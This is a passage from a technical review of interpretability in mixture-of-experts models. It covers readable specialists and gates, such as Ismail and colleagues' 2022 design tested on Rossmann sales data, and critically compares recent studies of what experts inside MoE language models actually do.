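| The output varies with the input as this model does | The weight is near 1 and nearly constant | The slopes of the weights and the predictions |
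| The model changed the output by a certain amount | Never, unless the weight is 0 | All the predictions and any later steps |
| The model was the right one to use | Never | Test results on similar inputs |

Most soft mixtures of complete models already compute all the models' predictions in order to blend them. An engineer can store these predictions with the weights and calculate each model's effect on the blend without running any model again.

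## Interpretable specialists and interpretable gates

Stored predictions show how much the night model changed an answer, but not how it reached its estimate of 30 metres. To explain the estimate, an engineer needs a night model with a role by rule. Some researchers therefore build specialists that people can read, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. Some also make the gate readable.

### A design from 2022

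*Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) uses linear models or small decision trees as specialists. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a coefficient and adds the results. The gate is either a linear model or a neural network. At prediction time, it selects one specialist for each input, so a single formula or tree produces each prediction. For time-series data, the gate also receives the specialists' recent errors.

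The main training loss is the third loss from 1991, which corrects each specialist according to its responsibility. Ismail and colleagues added terms for use, diversity and smoothness, and another that trains the gate to predict the outcome itself. They trained everything together, then froze the specialists and trained the gate further.

The term for use discourages collapse. If Uᵢ is the average weight of specialist i, the term equals

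(1/n) × [exp(−kU₁) + … + exp(−kUₙ)] − exp(−k).

The researchers wanted every specialist to have some work without forcing equal shares, but the term is still smallest when the shares are equal. With two specialists and k = 1 (the value of k in all their experiments), the term is 0.239 for equal shares, 0.266 for an 80–20 split, and 0.316 for complete collapse. Relative to equal shares, the 80–20 split therefore raises the penalty about a third as much as collapse does, almost the same proportion as under Shazeer and colleagues' penalty.

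The diversity term rewards specialists whose outputs differ from one another's but change little when noise is added to the input. The researchers set this term's weight to zero in many experiments, including all those on shop sales and electricity. The smoothness term penalises changes in the weights assigned to the specialists from one time step to the next, partly because people can follow a steady assignment more easily. It also helped accuracy. On the sales data, removing it raised the error by 14 per cent with a linear gate and 26 per cent with a neural one, more than removing any other component tested.

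### A forecast as an if-then rule

The clearest example is a two-specialist model that forecasts electricity use from three past readings. Call the readings from one, two and three steps back x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the specialists' recent errors e₁ and e₂. The linear gate computes a score for each specialist and picks the higher. Subtracting one score from the other turns the whole system into a short rule:

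- If 0.82x₃ + 0.15e₁ > 0.02x₁ + 0.08x₂ + 0.11e₂, forecast 1.17x₃ − 0.29x₂ − 0.049x₁.
- Otherwise, forecast 1.13x₃ − 0.23x₂ − 0.081x₁.

A person can work through this with a calculator, which meets Lipton's standard for a simulatable model. A reader can also notice things that would stay hidden in a neural network. For instance, a larger recent error by either specialist makes the gate more likely to choose that specialist again. The oldest reading also has by far the most influence, which is odd and raises the question of whether the paper numbers the readings in reverse.

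The two formulas are also nearly the same. If all three readings are 1, the first gives 0.831 and the second gives 0.819. A rule defines each specialist's role exactly, but choosing one specialist over the other hardly changes the forecast.

The models in the accuracy tests were much larger. They had ten linear specialists and used 336 past readings, so the specialists alone contained at least 3,360 coefficients. Each coefficient is only a multiplier, but there are too many for anyone to work through by hand.

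### Where the complexity goes

The sales data come from 1,115 shops in the Rossmann chain, with 30 features such as the number of customers and whether the shop is running a promotion. The table gives the root mean squared error of forecasts of daily sales, so lower is better. A plain neural network scored 458.

| System | Linear models | Soft decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no gate | 1,499 | 1,181 |
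| 20 specialists, linear gate | 1,299 | 821 |
| 20 specialists, neural gate | 671 | 548 |

With linear specialists, adding a linear gate lowered the error by 201, and replacing that gate with a neural one lowered it by another 627. About three quarters of the improvement over a single linear model came from the neural gate, which nobody can interpret. The specialists in the last row are no more complicated than those in the row above, so all the added complexity is in the gate. *CoCoAFusE* claims only that moving complexity into the gate preserves local explainability, meaning that each prediction still comes from simple parts.

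A local explanation can fail to predict what would happen if the input changed. For example, one specialist might predict sales of 10 euros per customer and another 2,000 euros plus 5 per customer. For a shop with 600 customers, the gate picks the first, which gives 6,000 euros. A manager who knows this formula expects 7,000 euros from 700 customers, but if the extra customers make the gate switch to the second specialist, the forecast falls to 5,500. The manager could calculate beforehand whether a linear gate would switch, but would have to run a neural gate to find out.

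The specialists depended less on the neural gate when they were trees, with the gate accounting for 43 per cent of their improvement. But a soft tree is harder to read than an ordinary one, because each branching point weighs all the features instead of testing one. The single tree in the table has five levels, which gives it 31 branching points with more than 900 coefficients in total. Using trees may therefore have shifted some of the complexity from the gate to the specialists.

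The shift isn't inevitable. In 27 comparisons on time series, the version with a linear gate had or shared the lowest error 16 times and the version with a neural gate 14 times. A single linear model already did well on many of these series, so a complicated gate had less to add.

Engineers can find mistakes by reading the specialists' coefficients, even when the gate is opaque. Ismail and colleagues made artificial data with three groups, in which the correct output was the first, second and third feature respectively. Both the linear gate and the neural gate sent most of each group to its own specialist. The specialists learned nearly the right formulas with the linear gate, but with the neural gate, the specialist that received the first group gave most weight to the second feature. An engineer who looked only at the assignments would have wrongly concluded that this specialist used the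 first feature.

### Sending hard cases to a neural network

Ismail and colleagues also built a hybrid, in which a first gate sends each case either to a pretrained neural network or to the interpretable specialists. Engineers can control how many cases the network handles by penalising its use. On the sales data, a hybrid with neural gates and tree specialists sent 43 per cent of cases to the trees and had an error of 452, slightly better than the network's 458. With linear gates, the trees handled 40 per cent of cases and the error was 487.

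In the first of these hybrids, each model was more accurate on the cases assigned to it. On the cases sent to the network, the network's error was 570, compared with 1,292 for a single tree. On the rest, the tree's error was 92 and the network's was 121. The researchers call the two groups difficult and easy, but "easy" only means that a simple model predicts these cases well. It would be more useful to describe what the easy cases have in common. Some may be days when a shop was closed, since the data mark such days and sales would then be zero.

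Other hybrids make that condition readable by pairing a list of if-then rules with a black box that receives the inputs no rule covers. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes algorithms by Ferry and colleagues that certify the rule list as optimal and let engineers control how many cases the rules handle. One version fits the rules first and then trains a black box for the remaining cases.

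### A test with fifteen people

The 2022 paper tests whether people can use the explanations, which is rare in this literature. Fifteen participants gave 77 responses about the sales data. For each example, they saw an explanation and judged whether a change in the input would raise the model's forecast, lower it or leave it the same. They were right 69 per cent of the time with the mixture's explanations and 42 per cent with SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among the input features. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. Participants trusted the mixture's explanation more in 87 per cent of cases.

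The gap is large, but the two explanations described different models. The mixture had a linear gate and 20 linear specialists, whereas SHAP explained a separate neural network. Participants may have done better because a linear model is easier to predict, whatever the explanation. They saw only the chosen specialist's coefficients, not the gate's rule. A single linear regression could provide the same kind of explanation, so the study provides little evidence about the value of dividing work among specialists. It also did not include a conventional ensemble.

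The instructions may have put SHAP at a further disadvantage. They told participants that a positive number means sales rise as the feature rises. That is true of a linear coefficient, but a SHAP value measures how far the feature's current value moved the prediction from a baseline. If a shop has fewer customers than average, SHAP can give "customers" a negative value even though more customers would raise the forecast. In the paper's example, a shop has 712 customers, and the two explanations assign 1.18 and −0.82 to that feature.

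SHAP values can contain a good deal of information that a computer can use. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turned them into a predictor that scored 0.895, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The opaque model scored 0.917, and an interpretable model fitted directly to the data scored 0.900.

### Later systems in which both parts are readable

Work since 2025 has widened the choice of interpretable components. In *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026) put three kinds of classifier under one linear gate: a shallow decision tree; a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with a straight boundary; and quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class and can produce curved boundaries.

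The better of two versions of the mixture was more accurate than a random forest, a conventional ensemble, on three of eight real datasets, equally accurate on one and less accurate on four. Its accuracy ranged from 85 per cent against the forest's 79 on census incomes to 73 against 80 on sonar signals. An engineer can therefore sometimes use readable specialists and a readable gate with little or no loss of accuracy.

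Often, though, the gate sent most or all cases to one classifier. On one real dataset it used only the tree, and on several artificial ones only the quadratic classifier. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that this can be useful evidence that one simple model is enough, but they have no criterion for distinguishing it from a training failure. When one classifier handled over 90 per cent of cases, they also trained it alone and reported the higher of the two accuracies. Some of the scores listed for the mixture may therefore come from a single model.

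The type of specialist can also mislead readers about the data. In one artificial dataset, the true boundary has two straight segments. The gate assigned one segment mainly to the linear classifier and the other to the quadratic one, so a reader might wrongly infer that the second segment is curved. *CoCoAFusE* gives a related example where one process changes smoothly into another. The ordinary mixture needed three linear specialists to describe these two processes, so the specialists did not match the processes one to one. The paper adds a second gate that controls how far the specialists merge, which recovers the correct number of specialists.

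*Mixtures of Transparent Local Models* (Diaby, Duchesne and Marchand, 2026) uses a gate that is easier to describe. Each linear specialist applies to inputs within a certain distance of a reference case, such as a typical client of an insurance company, and another model covers everything else. An applicant could dispute the explanation "we used this formula because you resemble this client". The regions can overlap, and training penalises specialists that make errors there. If two specialists still disagree about a new case, the system reports the ambiguity and leaves the decision to the user.

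### Readable formulas under an opaque gate

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) extends readable specialists to images and text. A neural network first converts the input into named concepts, such as "round" or "red", and a gate then selects a formula that uses only those concepts. When predicting a pendulum's position from a picture, the system recovered the true formula, 8 sin(θ) + 10, where θ is the angle. Its average error was 0.46, the same as with neural specialists, which had 706 elements compared with the formula's 6. Users can also choose which operations the formulas may contain, though allowing only addition and subtraction raised the error to 3.80.

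These counts leave out the gate, which De Santis and colleagues acknowledge is a black box. The gate receives the original image or text, so its choice of formula can depend on information missing from the concepts. That may be why using several formulas improved accuracy when the researchers removed some concepts. The selected formula is exact, but it may not fully explain the answer, because it doesn't show why the gate selected it.

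*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) measures how much a gate of this kind contributes. The model adds up one contribution per feature. Each feature has several small networks, weighted by a gate that receives all the features, and a penalty pushes the networks for a feature to agree. When they agree completely, the gate has no influence and the model is purely additive. On house prices, the error was 0.451 under a weak penalty and 0.582 under the strongest. The best opaque model had an error of 0.443, so the gate closed nearly all of the gap between a purely additive model and an opaque one.

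A construction in their proof shows how simple networks can combine to produce a complicated effect. Two networks for one feature output 10u and −10u, with weights w and 1 − w that depend on a second feature. Their combined contribution is 10u(2w − 1), which is 2u when w is 0.6 and −4u when w is 0.3. Both networks are easy to read, but a reader also needs the gate's weights to tell whether the first feature raises or lowers the prediction.

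### Readable gates over opaque language models

Some routers for complete language models have the opposite arrangement, a readable gate over opaque specialists. *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) describes a router based on regular expressions, patterns that a program looks for in text. *Routesplain* (2025) routes questions about software by first identifying named concepts in them. A person can see when the router has identified the wrong concept and correct it, which changes the choice of model. *LLMRank* (2025) also uses readable features of the question, and reports achieving 89.2 per cent of a perfect router's value in balancing quality against cost.

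## The roles of experts inside language models

A router over complete language models makes one choice per question, and an engineer can test every model it might choose. In a large mixture-of-experts language model, routers make hundreds of choices per token among experts that cannot answer anything alone. Such a model may use as little as 2 to 15 per cent of its parameters on an input to save computation, according to Lasy and colleagues. Training usually also pushes the routers to spread tokens evenly over the experts, regardless of what each expert learns to do. Developers want experts to specialise, but *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* notes that their aim is practical, since experts that all learned the same thing would waste capacity.

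Researchers usually compare these experts with one another or with a dense model, which runs all its parameters on every token. None of the studies below compares them with a conventional ensemble. The studies can therefore show whether a router gives experts roles, but not that those roles make a model easier to explain than an average of several models.

Papers from 2024 reached conflicting conclusions about the roles of experts. "Mixtral of Experts" found no obvious pattern by topic, "OpenMoE" found that routing mostly followed token identity, and "OLMoE" found experts that favoured particular domains. All three based their findings on how often the router picked each expert. Studies from 2026 measure more than that, but their conclusions still seem to conflict.

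### Weight times output size

Since a selected expert may do almost nothing, Herbst and colleagues don't rely on counts of selections. An expert affects the prediction only by adding a vector to the token's internal representation, so they measure its activity on token x as

gᵢ(x) ‖Eᵢ(x)‖,

the router's weight times the length of the expert's output vector. An expert with a weight of 0.4 and an output of length 0.5 scores 0.2. Another with a weight of only 0.1 and an output of length 6 scores 0.6, so it counts as three times as active.

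This measure is closer to a role by effect than the weight alone, but it ignores direction. Two experts can add long vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel out. Later layers may also make little use of a long vector.

Herbst and colleagues had a language model write each expert's one-sentence label from the 20 passages that activated it most and the tokens it promoted most at its peaks of activity. They labelled every expert in 14 layers of three models. One expert in OLMoE continues chemical names such as "glutamine". Another completes abbreviations from role-playing games, such as "DR" for "Damage Reduction". An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. The researchers conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks, and that "biology expert" and "comma expert" both describe most of them poorly.

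They also sorted the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared the tokens each expert promotes with the average for its layer. In late layers the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as further evidence against broad specialists. But finer categories nearly always reveal more difference. If an expert promotes science words as often as the rest of its layer but only ever biological ones, the difference appears once "science" is split, and splitting a category can't hide a difference that was already visible. We would therefore expect broad specialists to show a larger difference at 5,000 clusters too. Only a small difference at 10 clusters would be evidence against them, and only if those clusters resembled subjects.

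### Probes of single neurons

Herbst and colleagues labeled whole experts because of an earlier result about neurons, the individual units inside an expert. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX and computer code. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect the concept from the activity of 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect the concept, that neuron tracks it cleanly.

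Probes worked better on experts than on dense networks, and the gap was widest for probes that used one neuron. Models that use a smaller fraction of their experts on each token did best. OLMoE also beat the dense model OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters per token, so size does not explain the result.

However, two features of the comparison favour experts. First, the researchers probed every layer of the dense models and every expert of the mixtures, and reported the best result for each concept. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, or 1,024 candidates, while a dense model has one candidate per layer, or a few dozen at most. The best result from a larger set of candidates will usually look better. Second, they tested each expert only on tokens that its router had sent to it. The samples began with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, but this filtering can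 make them unbalanced, which can inflate a probe's score.

Even if each neuron in an expert tracked only one concept, the expert would not necessarily have a single role, because it could contain hundreds of neurons that track unrelated concepts.

### How the choice of negatives changes a score

Most of the labels scored above 0.8 on F1, and those for Qwen3 often scored above 0.9. To get these scores, a second language model read each label and judged which of 20 passages fitted it. Ten were positives, in which the expert had been highly active, and ten were negatives, in which other experts of the same layer had been. F1 is calculated from the judge's answers:

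F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

On a test with 10 positive and 10 negative passages, a judge who accepts every passage gets an F1 of 20/30, or 0.67, without using any label. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positives and 85 negatives, because the routers in their models pick each expert for about one token in eight. Accepting every passage in that test gives an F1 of 30/115, or 0.26.

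The same label can therefore get very different scores depending on the mix of positives and negatives. Suppose a judge using the label recognises 80 per cent of positives and wrongly accepts 20 per cent of negatives. With ten positives and ten negatives, F1 is 0.80. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, the judge makes 12 hits, 3 misses and 17 false alarms, and F1 falls to 0.55.

Lasy and colleagues applied their test to both the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues and their own, which describes an expert by many text features.

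| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting every passage | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's usual tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Descriptions by Lasy and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.60 |

In OLMoE, the one-sentence labels did worse than a plain list of tokens, and for 19 per cent of experts they scored zero because they were too narrow. The change in balance explains only part of the drop from above 0.8. Lasy and colleagues also told the judge to be stricter, and they drew their positives from all passages where the router had picked the expert, rather than from those where it was most active. Herbst and colleagues' labels describe an expert's strongest contributions, while the second test is about when the router selects it.

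The negative examples in the first test were probably also too easy. A passage in which some other expert was active will often be about another subject, so the label "LaTeX" would pass about as well as "closing brackets in LaTeX". To distinguish these labels, the test would need LaTeX passages in which the expert was barely active.

The better descriptions are far from complete. In gpt-oss-20b their precision was 0.47, so the router had picked an expert in slightly less than half of the cases where the judge expected it to. Lasy and colleagues reported an improvement of 77 per cent over earlier methods in their conference abstract, but about 65 per cent over token lists in the later text.

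### Unrelated jobs in one expert

Lasy and colleagues call their explanation superposed specialisation. On this view, an expert specialises in a collection of narrow, largely unrelated things. One of their descriptions covers both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

They give two reasons to expect this. The first is that if one expert handled all of cookery, a recipe would require many of its abilities at once, and these would interfere with each other. C directives and spices almost never occur together, so one expert can handle both without this problem.

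The second reason is load balancing. Suppose a batch of training text consists of 800 tokens from a cookery book, and the router must spread them evenly over eight experts. Each expert gets 100 tokens, even if one of them would otherwise have specialised in cookery. The next batch might be a legal contract, which the router would also have to split evenly among all eight.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* gives a derivation that fits this second argument. A token's internal representation can be written as hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is common to all the tokens in a batch and ξᵢ is particular to one. If μ raised the scores of some experts above others, it would do so for every token, and the load would be uneven. To balance the load, the router must learn to give μ the same score for every expert, so that μ no longer affects the weights. In a batch about cookery, the subject is much of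 what the tokens have in common, so balancing the load pushes the router to ignore it. The proof assumes a simplified load-balancing penalty and small scores. The paper reports the predicted suppression in gpt-oss-20b, but not in two models that their developers had balanced without such a penalty.

This argument is weaker for large batches, which mix many subjects. OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens, yet its experts are about as mixed as those of gpt-oss-20b. So either interference matters more, or the balancing happened over smaller pieces of each batch.

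The main evidence for superposed specialisation is the number of clusters among an expert's 20 most predictive features, which averaged 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Picking 20 features at random would give an average of 16.6 clusters, calculated as 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) on the assumption that there are 50 clusters of equal size. If ten large clusters held 60 per cent of the features and forty small ones held the rest, the chance figure would fall to 14.4, and the experts would look even less coherent by comparison. But features in different clusters can still be related, as "Java imports" and "Java error messages" would be, so 11 clusters may cover fewer than 11 subjects.

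### What an expert contributes to a feature

Experts look more coherent when researchers measure what they produce. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a vector as a short list of active features, drawn here from a dictionary of about a million. Because the layer's output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, the strength of each feature splits exactly into one contribution per expert, plus a constant:

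strength = Σ gⱼ (w · uⱼ) + b,

where uⱼ is expert j's output and w is the direction that the feature detects. If expert A has a weight of 0.1 and its output scores 40 on the feature, it contributes 4. If expert B has a weight of 0.4 and its output scores 5, it contributes 2. Expert A supplies two thirds of the total with a quarter of B's weight.

In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to an active feature supplied 51 per cent of it on average, while the largest router weight averaged 23 per cent. Part of that gap would appear even if experts had no preferences, because multiplying the weights by any other varying quantity and then taking the largest result tends to increase the top share. Particular experts also kept supplying the same features, which is stronger evidence of preferences. For 62 per cent of features in that layer, exactly one of the 128 experts had an average share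 of at least a fifth.

Zhuo and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to describe the features that each expert dominated in this sense. Of the features that expert 50 dominated, 86.7 per cent were about Java, compared with 1.9 per cent of features drawn from the other experts. The figures were 78.6 and 3.5 per cent for an expert in web-page code, 78.1 and 2.0 for one in geometry, and 59.1 and 6.7 for one in arithmetic and polynomials. GPT-5.5 also sorted the labels of all 128 experts into eleven groups. The largest were computing (28 experts), text form, such as punctuation and document structure (21), and mathematics and reasoning (20), while only one label mentioned art.

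The four percentages come from experts that the researchers picked as illustrations. Expert 72 would have scored lower because its label, "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", combines two unrelated subjects. It is as clear a case of superposed specialisation as the expert for C directives and spices. The percentages are also based on counts of features, and an autoencoder may divide Java into hundreds of slightly different features. An expert with 87 per cent Java features therefore may not do 87 per cent of its work on Java.

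Zhuo and colleagues also list the tokens that the router sends to expert 72, which shows how much the method matters. Most are words such as "the", "and" and "of", so counting tokens would have suggested that the expert has no subject. But one of the expert's features becomes active only at the symbol "<=" in the loop of a binary search. In a list of tokens, this would appear as "<=" with no hint of its purpose.

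### Neurons that cross expert boundaries

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, score single neurons by weight times output size. In six models, they identified the highest-scoring 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. The sets from two samples of text in the same domain overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for different domains and about 6 per cent expected for random sets.

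Neurons that are important to only one domain are concentrated in a minority of experts. For a typical domain, 13 to 23 per cent of experts held more than their share of these neurons, and together held 66 to 83 per cent of them. On new text, the router also sent these experts more tokens from their own domain than from the others, by 26 percentage points in Qwen3 but only 4 in the older Qwen1.5.

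An expert can therefore serve several domains even if the router picks it more often for one of them, which is how Zhou and colleagues reconcile the earlier reports. The measure itself creates some of the agreement between neurons and routing, because a neuron scores higher if the router picks its expert more often. After the researchers corrected for this, the typical correlation fell from a range of 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, but it stayed positive in every model.

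Which neurons were important depended on the format of the task as well as its subject. Two samples of multiple-choice questions shared 67 per cent of their important neurons, and two samples of open-ended tasks shared 61 per cent. A multiple-choice sample and an open-ended sample with the same kind of content shared only 35 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues also followed OLMoE through training. Between consecutive saved versions, the ranking of experts by importance hardly changed (a correlation of 0.99), but the ranking of neurons changed more (0.94). Between the first and last versions from pre-training, the correlation for neurons was only 0.34. An engineer who labels an expert early in training should therefore label it again later, even if the router still treats it the same way.

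### Routing and the geometry of representations

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* explains expert choice without referring to subjects. A typical router is a linear map P, so for two tokens with representations h₁ and h₂ the scores differ by

Ph₁ − Ph₂ = P(h₁ − h₂).

When two representations are nearly equal, their scores are too, so the router picks nearly the same experts. Different representations can also lead to the same experts, because P can give them similar scores. Tests on five models showed both patterns. The paper concludes that understanding the experts is at least as hard as understanding the representations, which researchers can't yet do.

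The argument is sound and compatible with specialisation by subject. Any gate that computes linear scores depends on geometry in this way, including one that separates day from night perfectly. If a model represents legal and medical text differently, its router can separate them. The formula explains how a router can separate text by subject, but it does not show how often routers do so.

The paper's experiments used solutions by 60 language models to 30 competition problems in mathematics, and recorded which experts in three mixtures contributed most to processing each solution. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60 per cent of these experts, and so did solutions to different problems by the same model. The experts used therefore depended about as much on which model wrote the solution as on which problem it solved. One explanation is that experts don't specialise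 only in subjects such as geometry or algebra. Many of those described by Zhuo and colleagues handle layout, punctuation and other matters of form, in which writers differ.

Another experiment qualifies the paper's finding that deep layers use nearly the same experts for unrelated inputs. In gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon activated almost identical experts in late layers while the model was reading, but the patterns diverged once it began to write its answer. The researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers. This raised the prediction loss by less than 10 per cent on prompts but substantially on generated answers. They suspect that, during reading, late layers were already preparing the model's standard opening words, which are the same for any prompt. ERNIE-4.5, which has no standard opening, showed no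 comparable effect. Most earlier studies examined short prompts, so they would have missed what the experts do while a model writes.

### A committee shared across subjects

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, report the strongest evidence against specialisation by subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains, and averaged the router's weights for each domain in three models. The sets of top experts for any two domains had an average overlap of 0.87, measured as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. With eight experts per domain, sharing seven would give an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs of domains must have had nearly the same experts. The researchers call the most stable of these experts a "standing committee". In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a committee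 of three out of 64 experts received 60.7 per cent of the weight, compared with 4.7 per cent if all the experts had received equal shares.

By default, though, the weights come from the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts commonly end with the same words, such as "Answer:", and the model then has to produce a letter, whatever the subject. A router that followed tokens or narrow tasks perfectly would therefore pick the same experts there for law and for chemistry. The findings by Zhou and colleagues on format also support this explanation. So does load balancing during training, since three experts could hardly take most of the weight over ordinary text if the balancing had worked at all. Wang and colleagues add supplementary results on web pages, which have no such common ending, but their main figures can't distinguish a committee for all subjects from one for answering multiple-choice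 questions.

A weaker version of the claim has independent support. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) averaged weights over whole questions and answers and found that about 5 per cent of experts ranked near the top for many unrelated questions. They treated these as generalists and excluded them from their search for experts that hold particular facts.

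Wang and colleagues also switched off the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. In the layers they highlight, the share of correct answers fell from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3 to more than 35 per cent. The model clearly needs these experts, but the researchers' suggestion that it needs them for reasoning is less certain. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had only lost its knowledge could still get a quarter of them right by guessing. With the committee in a deep layer switched off, the model was right on about 5 per cent of the questions it answered, which looks more like a breakdown in how it responds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the committee with random experts or with others that the router uses equally often.

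### Attribution and removal

Herbst and colleagues call one of their tests causal, although they removed nothing. They took ten random experts from each of three layers of OLMoE and had a language model write sentences based on each label, with a trigger word where the expert should become active and a target word that it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. They then used direct logit attribution, which estimates how much of the target's score comes straight from the expert's output:

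contribution to token t ≈ (rescaled expert output) · (vector for token t).

This attribution leaves out everything that later layers do. Suppose an expert directly adds 2 to the score of "room", and later layers respond by lowering the score by 1.5. The attribution is 2, but removing the expert would lower the score by only 0.5. The gap may be large for an expert in layer 4 of a 16-layer model, because many later layers use its output.

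In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the target word or among the top eight. The top-eight criterion is easy to meet, because OLMoE activates eight experts per token and the other 56 contribute zero, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all is among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80 per cent of the time. Herbst and colleagues present this as confirmation, but a router that picked 8 of 64 experts at random would leave a given expert out 87.5 per cent of the time. The contrast between sentences written for the expert and sentences written for others still suggests that the labels help to predict where an expert will be used.

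Bandarkar and colleagues asked two models the same factual questions in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that received more weight in the languages where the model answered correctly than in those where it failed. For each question, they then switched off about 20 such experts, out of roughly 6,000, and asked again. The model no longer gave the right answer in over 40 per cent of cases.

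That is a large effect for 0.3 per cent of the experts, so they have a role by effect on that one question. The researchers selected a new group for each question, so the result doesn't make any of them "the expert on early humans". The model still answered correctly in more than half the cases, and Bandarkar and colleagues infer that these models store knowledge redundantly and in many places. The method works only for facts a model recalls in some languages and not in others. Facts it recalls in every language may be stored even more widely.

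### Which findings are compatible

Suppose the router picks one expert for Java code, spices and many commas, but the expert's output is large on Java and small on the rest. Lasy and colleagues would find several unrelated features behind its selection, while Zhuo and colleagues would find mostly Java among the features it dominates. A label based on its 20 most active passages would also be about Java, and would predict its selection badly. These findings are compatible because the first describes a role by assignment, while the other two come closer to describing a role by effect, though only within one layer. If the router also picked this expert at the end of every exam question, the expert could belong to a committee as well.

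Some of the disagreement is real, however. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are coherent enough for a short label, but expert 72, which covers both algorithms and fitness, is a counterexample even when judged by what it contributes. Nobody knows how common such experts are, because Zhuo and colleagues report theme percentages for only four experts. The answer probably varies with the model, because each expert has fewer features to cover when a layer has more experts. Each layer has 32 experts in gpt-oss-20b, 64 in OLMoE and 128 in Qwen3. Herbst and colleagues' labels scored best on Qwen3, which Lasy and colleagues did not test.

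None of these studies establishes a role by competence, which would require sending the same tokens through a different expert and finding that the model predicts worse. The removal experiments come closest, but they show that a model needs certain experts, not that other experts would do the job worse. The labels aren't roles by rule either. A label such as "closes brackets in LaTeX" lets a reader guess roughly what an expert will promote, but not calculate its output.

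### Routers designed to be readable

Some researchers have tried to build the explanation into the router. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give each expert an anchor, a vector that the model learns in training. The router's score for an expert is

rᵢ = τ cos(h, aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the anchor, τ is a learned constant and the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The router then picks the experts whose anchors are most similar to the token.

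With 256 experts per layer and otherwise identical training, perplexity was 12.57 with anchors and 12.45 with an ordinary linear router. Under a second training schedule, it was 12.52 with anchors and 12.57 with the linear router, so the more readable router did not consistently worsen perplexity. It did not produce clearer roles either, since the experts scored about the same with both routers on two measures of how coherent and distinct their tokens were. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that specialisation depends mainly on the training recipe. One part of that recipe, a penalty for using experts too little or too much, reduced the share of unused experts from around 30 per cent to between 0 and 6 per cent, and it worked with both kinds of router.

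It is debatable how much easier the anchors are to interpret than the vectors in a linear router. A linear router also scores each expert by taking the dot product of the token's vector and a vector for that expert, which equals their cosine similarity times their lengths. Removing the lengths makes scores easier to compare, but an anchor is still a list of 512 numbers, and the similarity can't be interpreted until someone finds out what kind of token lies near the anchor.

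In a second system, the same researchers simplified the experts too. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, describe experts that each read one direction and write one direction:

output = weight × s(d · h) × u,

where d and u are fixed vectors and s is a simple curved function. Such an expert can only add more or less of u, so a reader can learn what it writes by finding the words whose vectors are most similar to u. For one expert these are "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". This comes closer to a role by rule than anything in an ordinary language model.

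Even so, on manual inspection, only about 15 per cent of the 8,192 experts were clear specialists. Another 8 per cent turned one kind of word into another, such as verbs into endings. A further 12 per cent collected very common tokens and debris, and the remaining 65 per cent were moderately mixed. An expert with a single output direction can still promote unrelated words.

The clear specialists had effects that matched their names. Blocking a time expert lowered the probability of time words by 34 per cent on suitable prompts, and blocking a geography expert lowered that of place names by 23 per cent. Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but this is a weak control, because the router uses only about a dozen of a layer's 1,024 experts on any token, so a random one would rarely have been in use. Blocking the chosen experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" also had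 almost no effect, apparently because the router seldom picked them for the test prompts. In a more flexible test across 44 prompts, moving tokens' positions towards the time expert's anchor typically made time words about four times as probable.

These models have at most 84 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than Qwen3-30B-A3B, and full-sized experts write in many directions. Ternovtsii and Bilak also achieved comparable steering with a linear router, but to find the right expert they first had to run prompts from each category through the model to see which experts became active. With anchors, they could look the expert up.

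## How to check a claimed role

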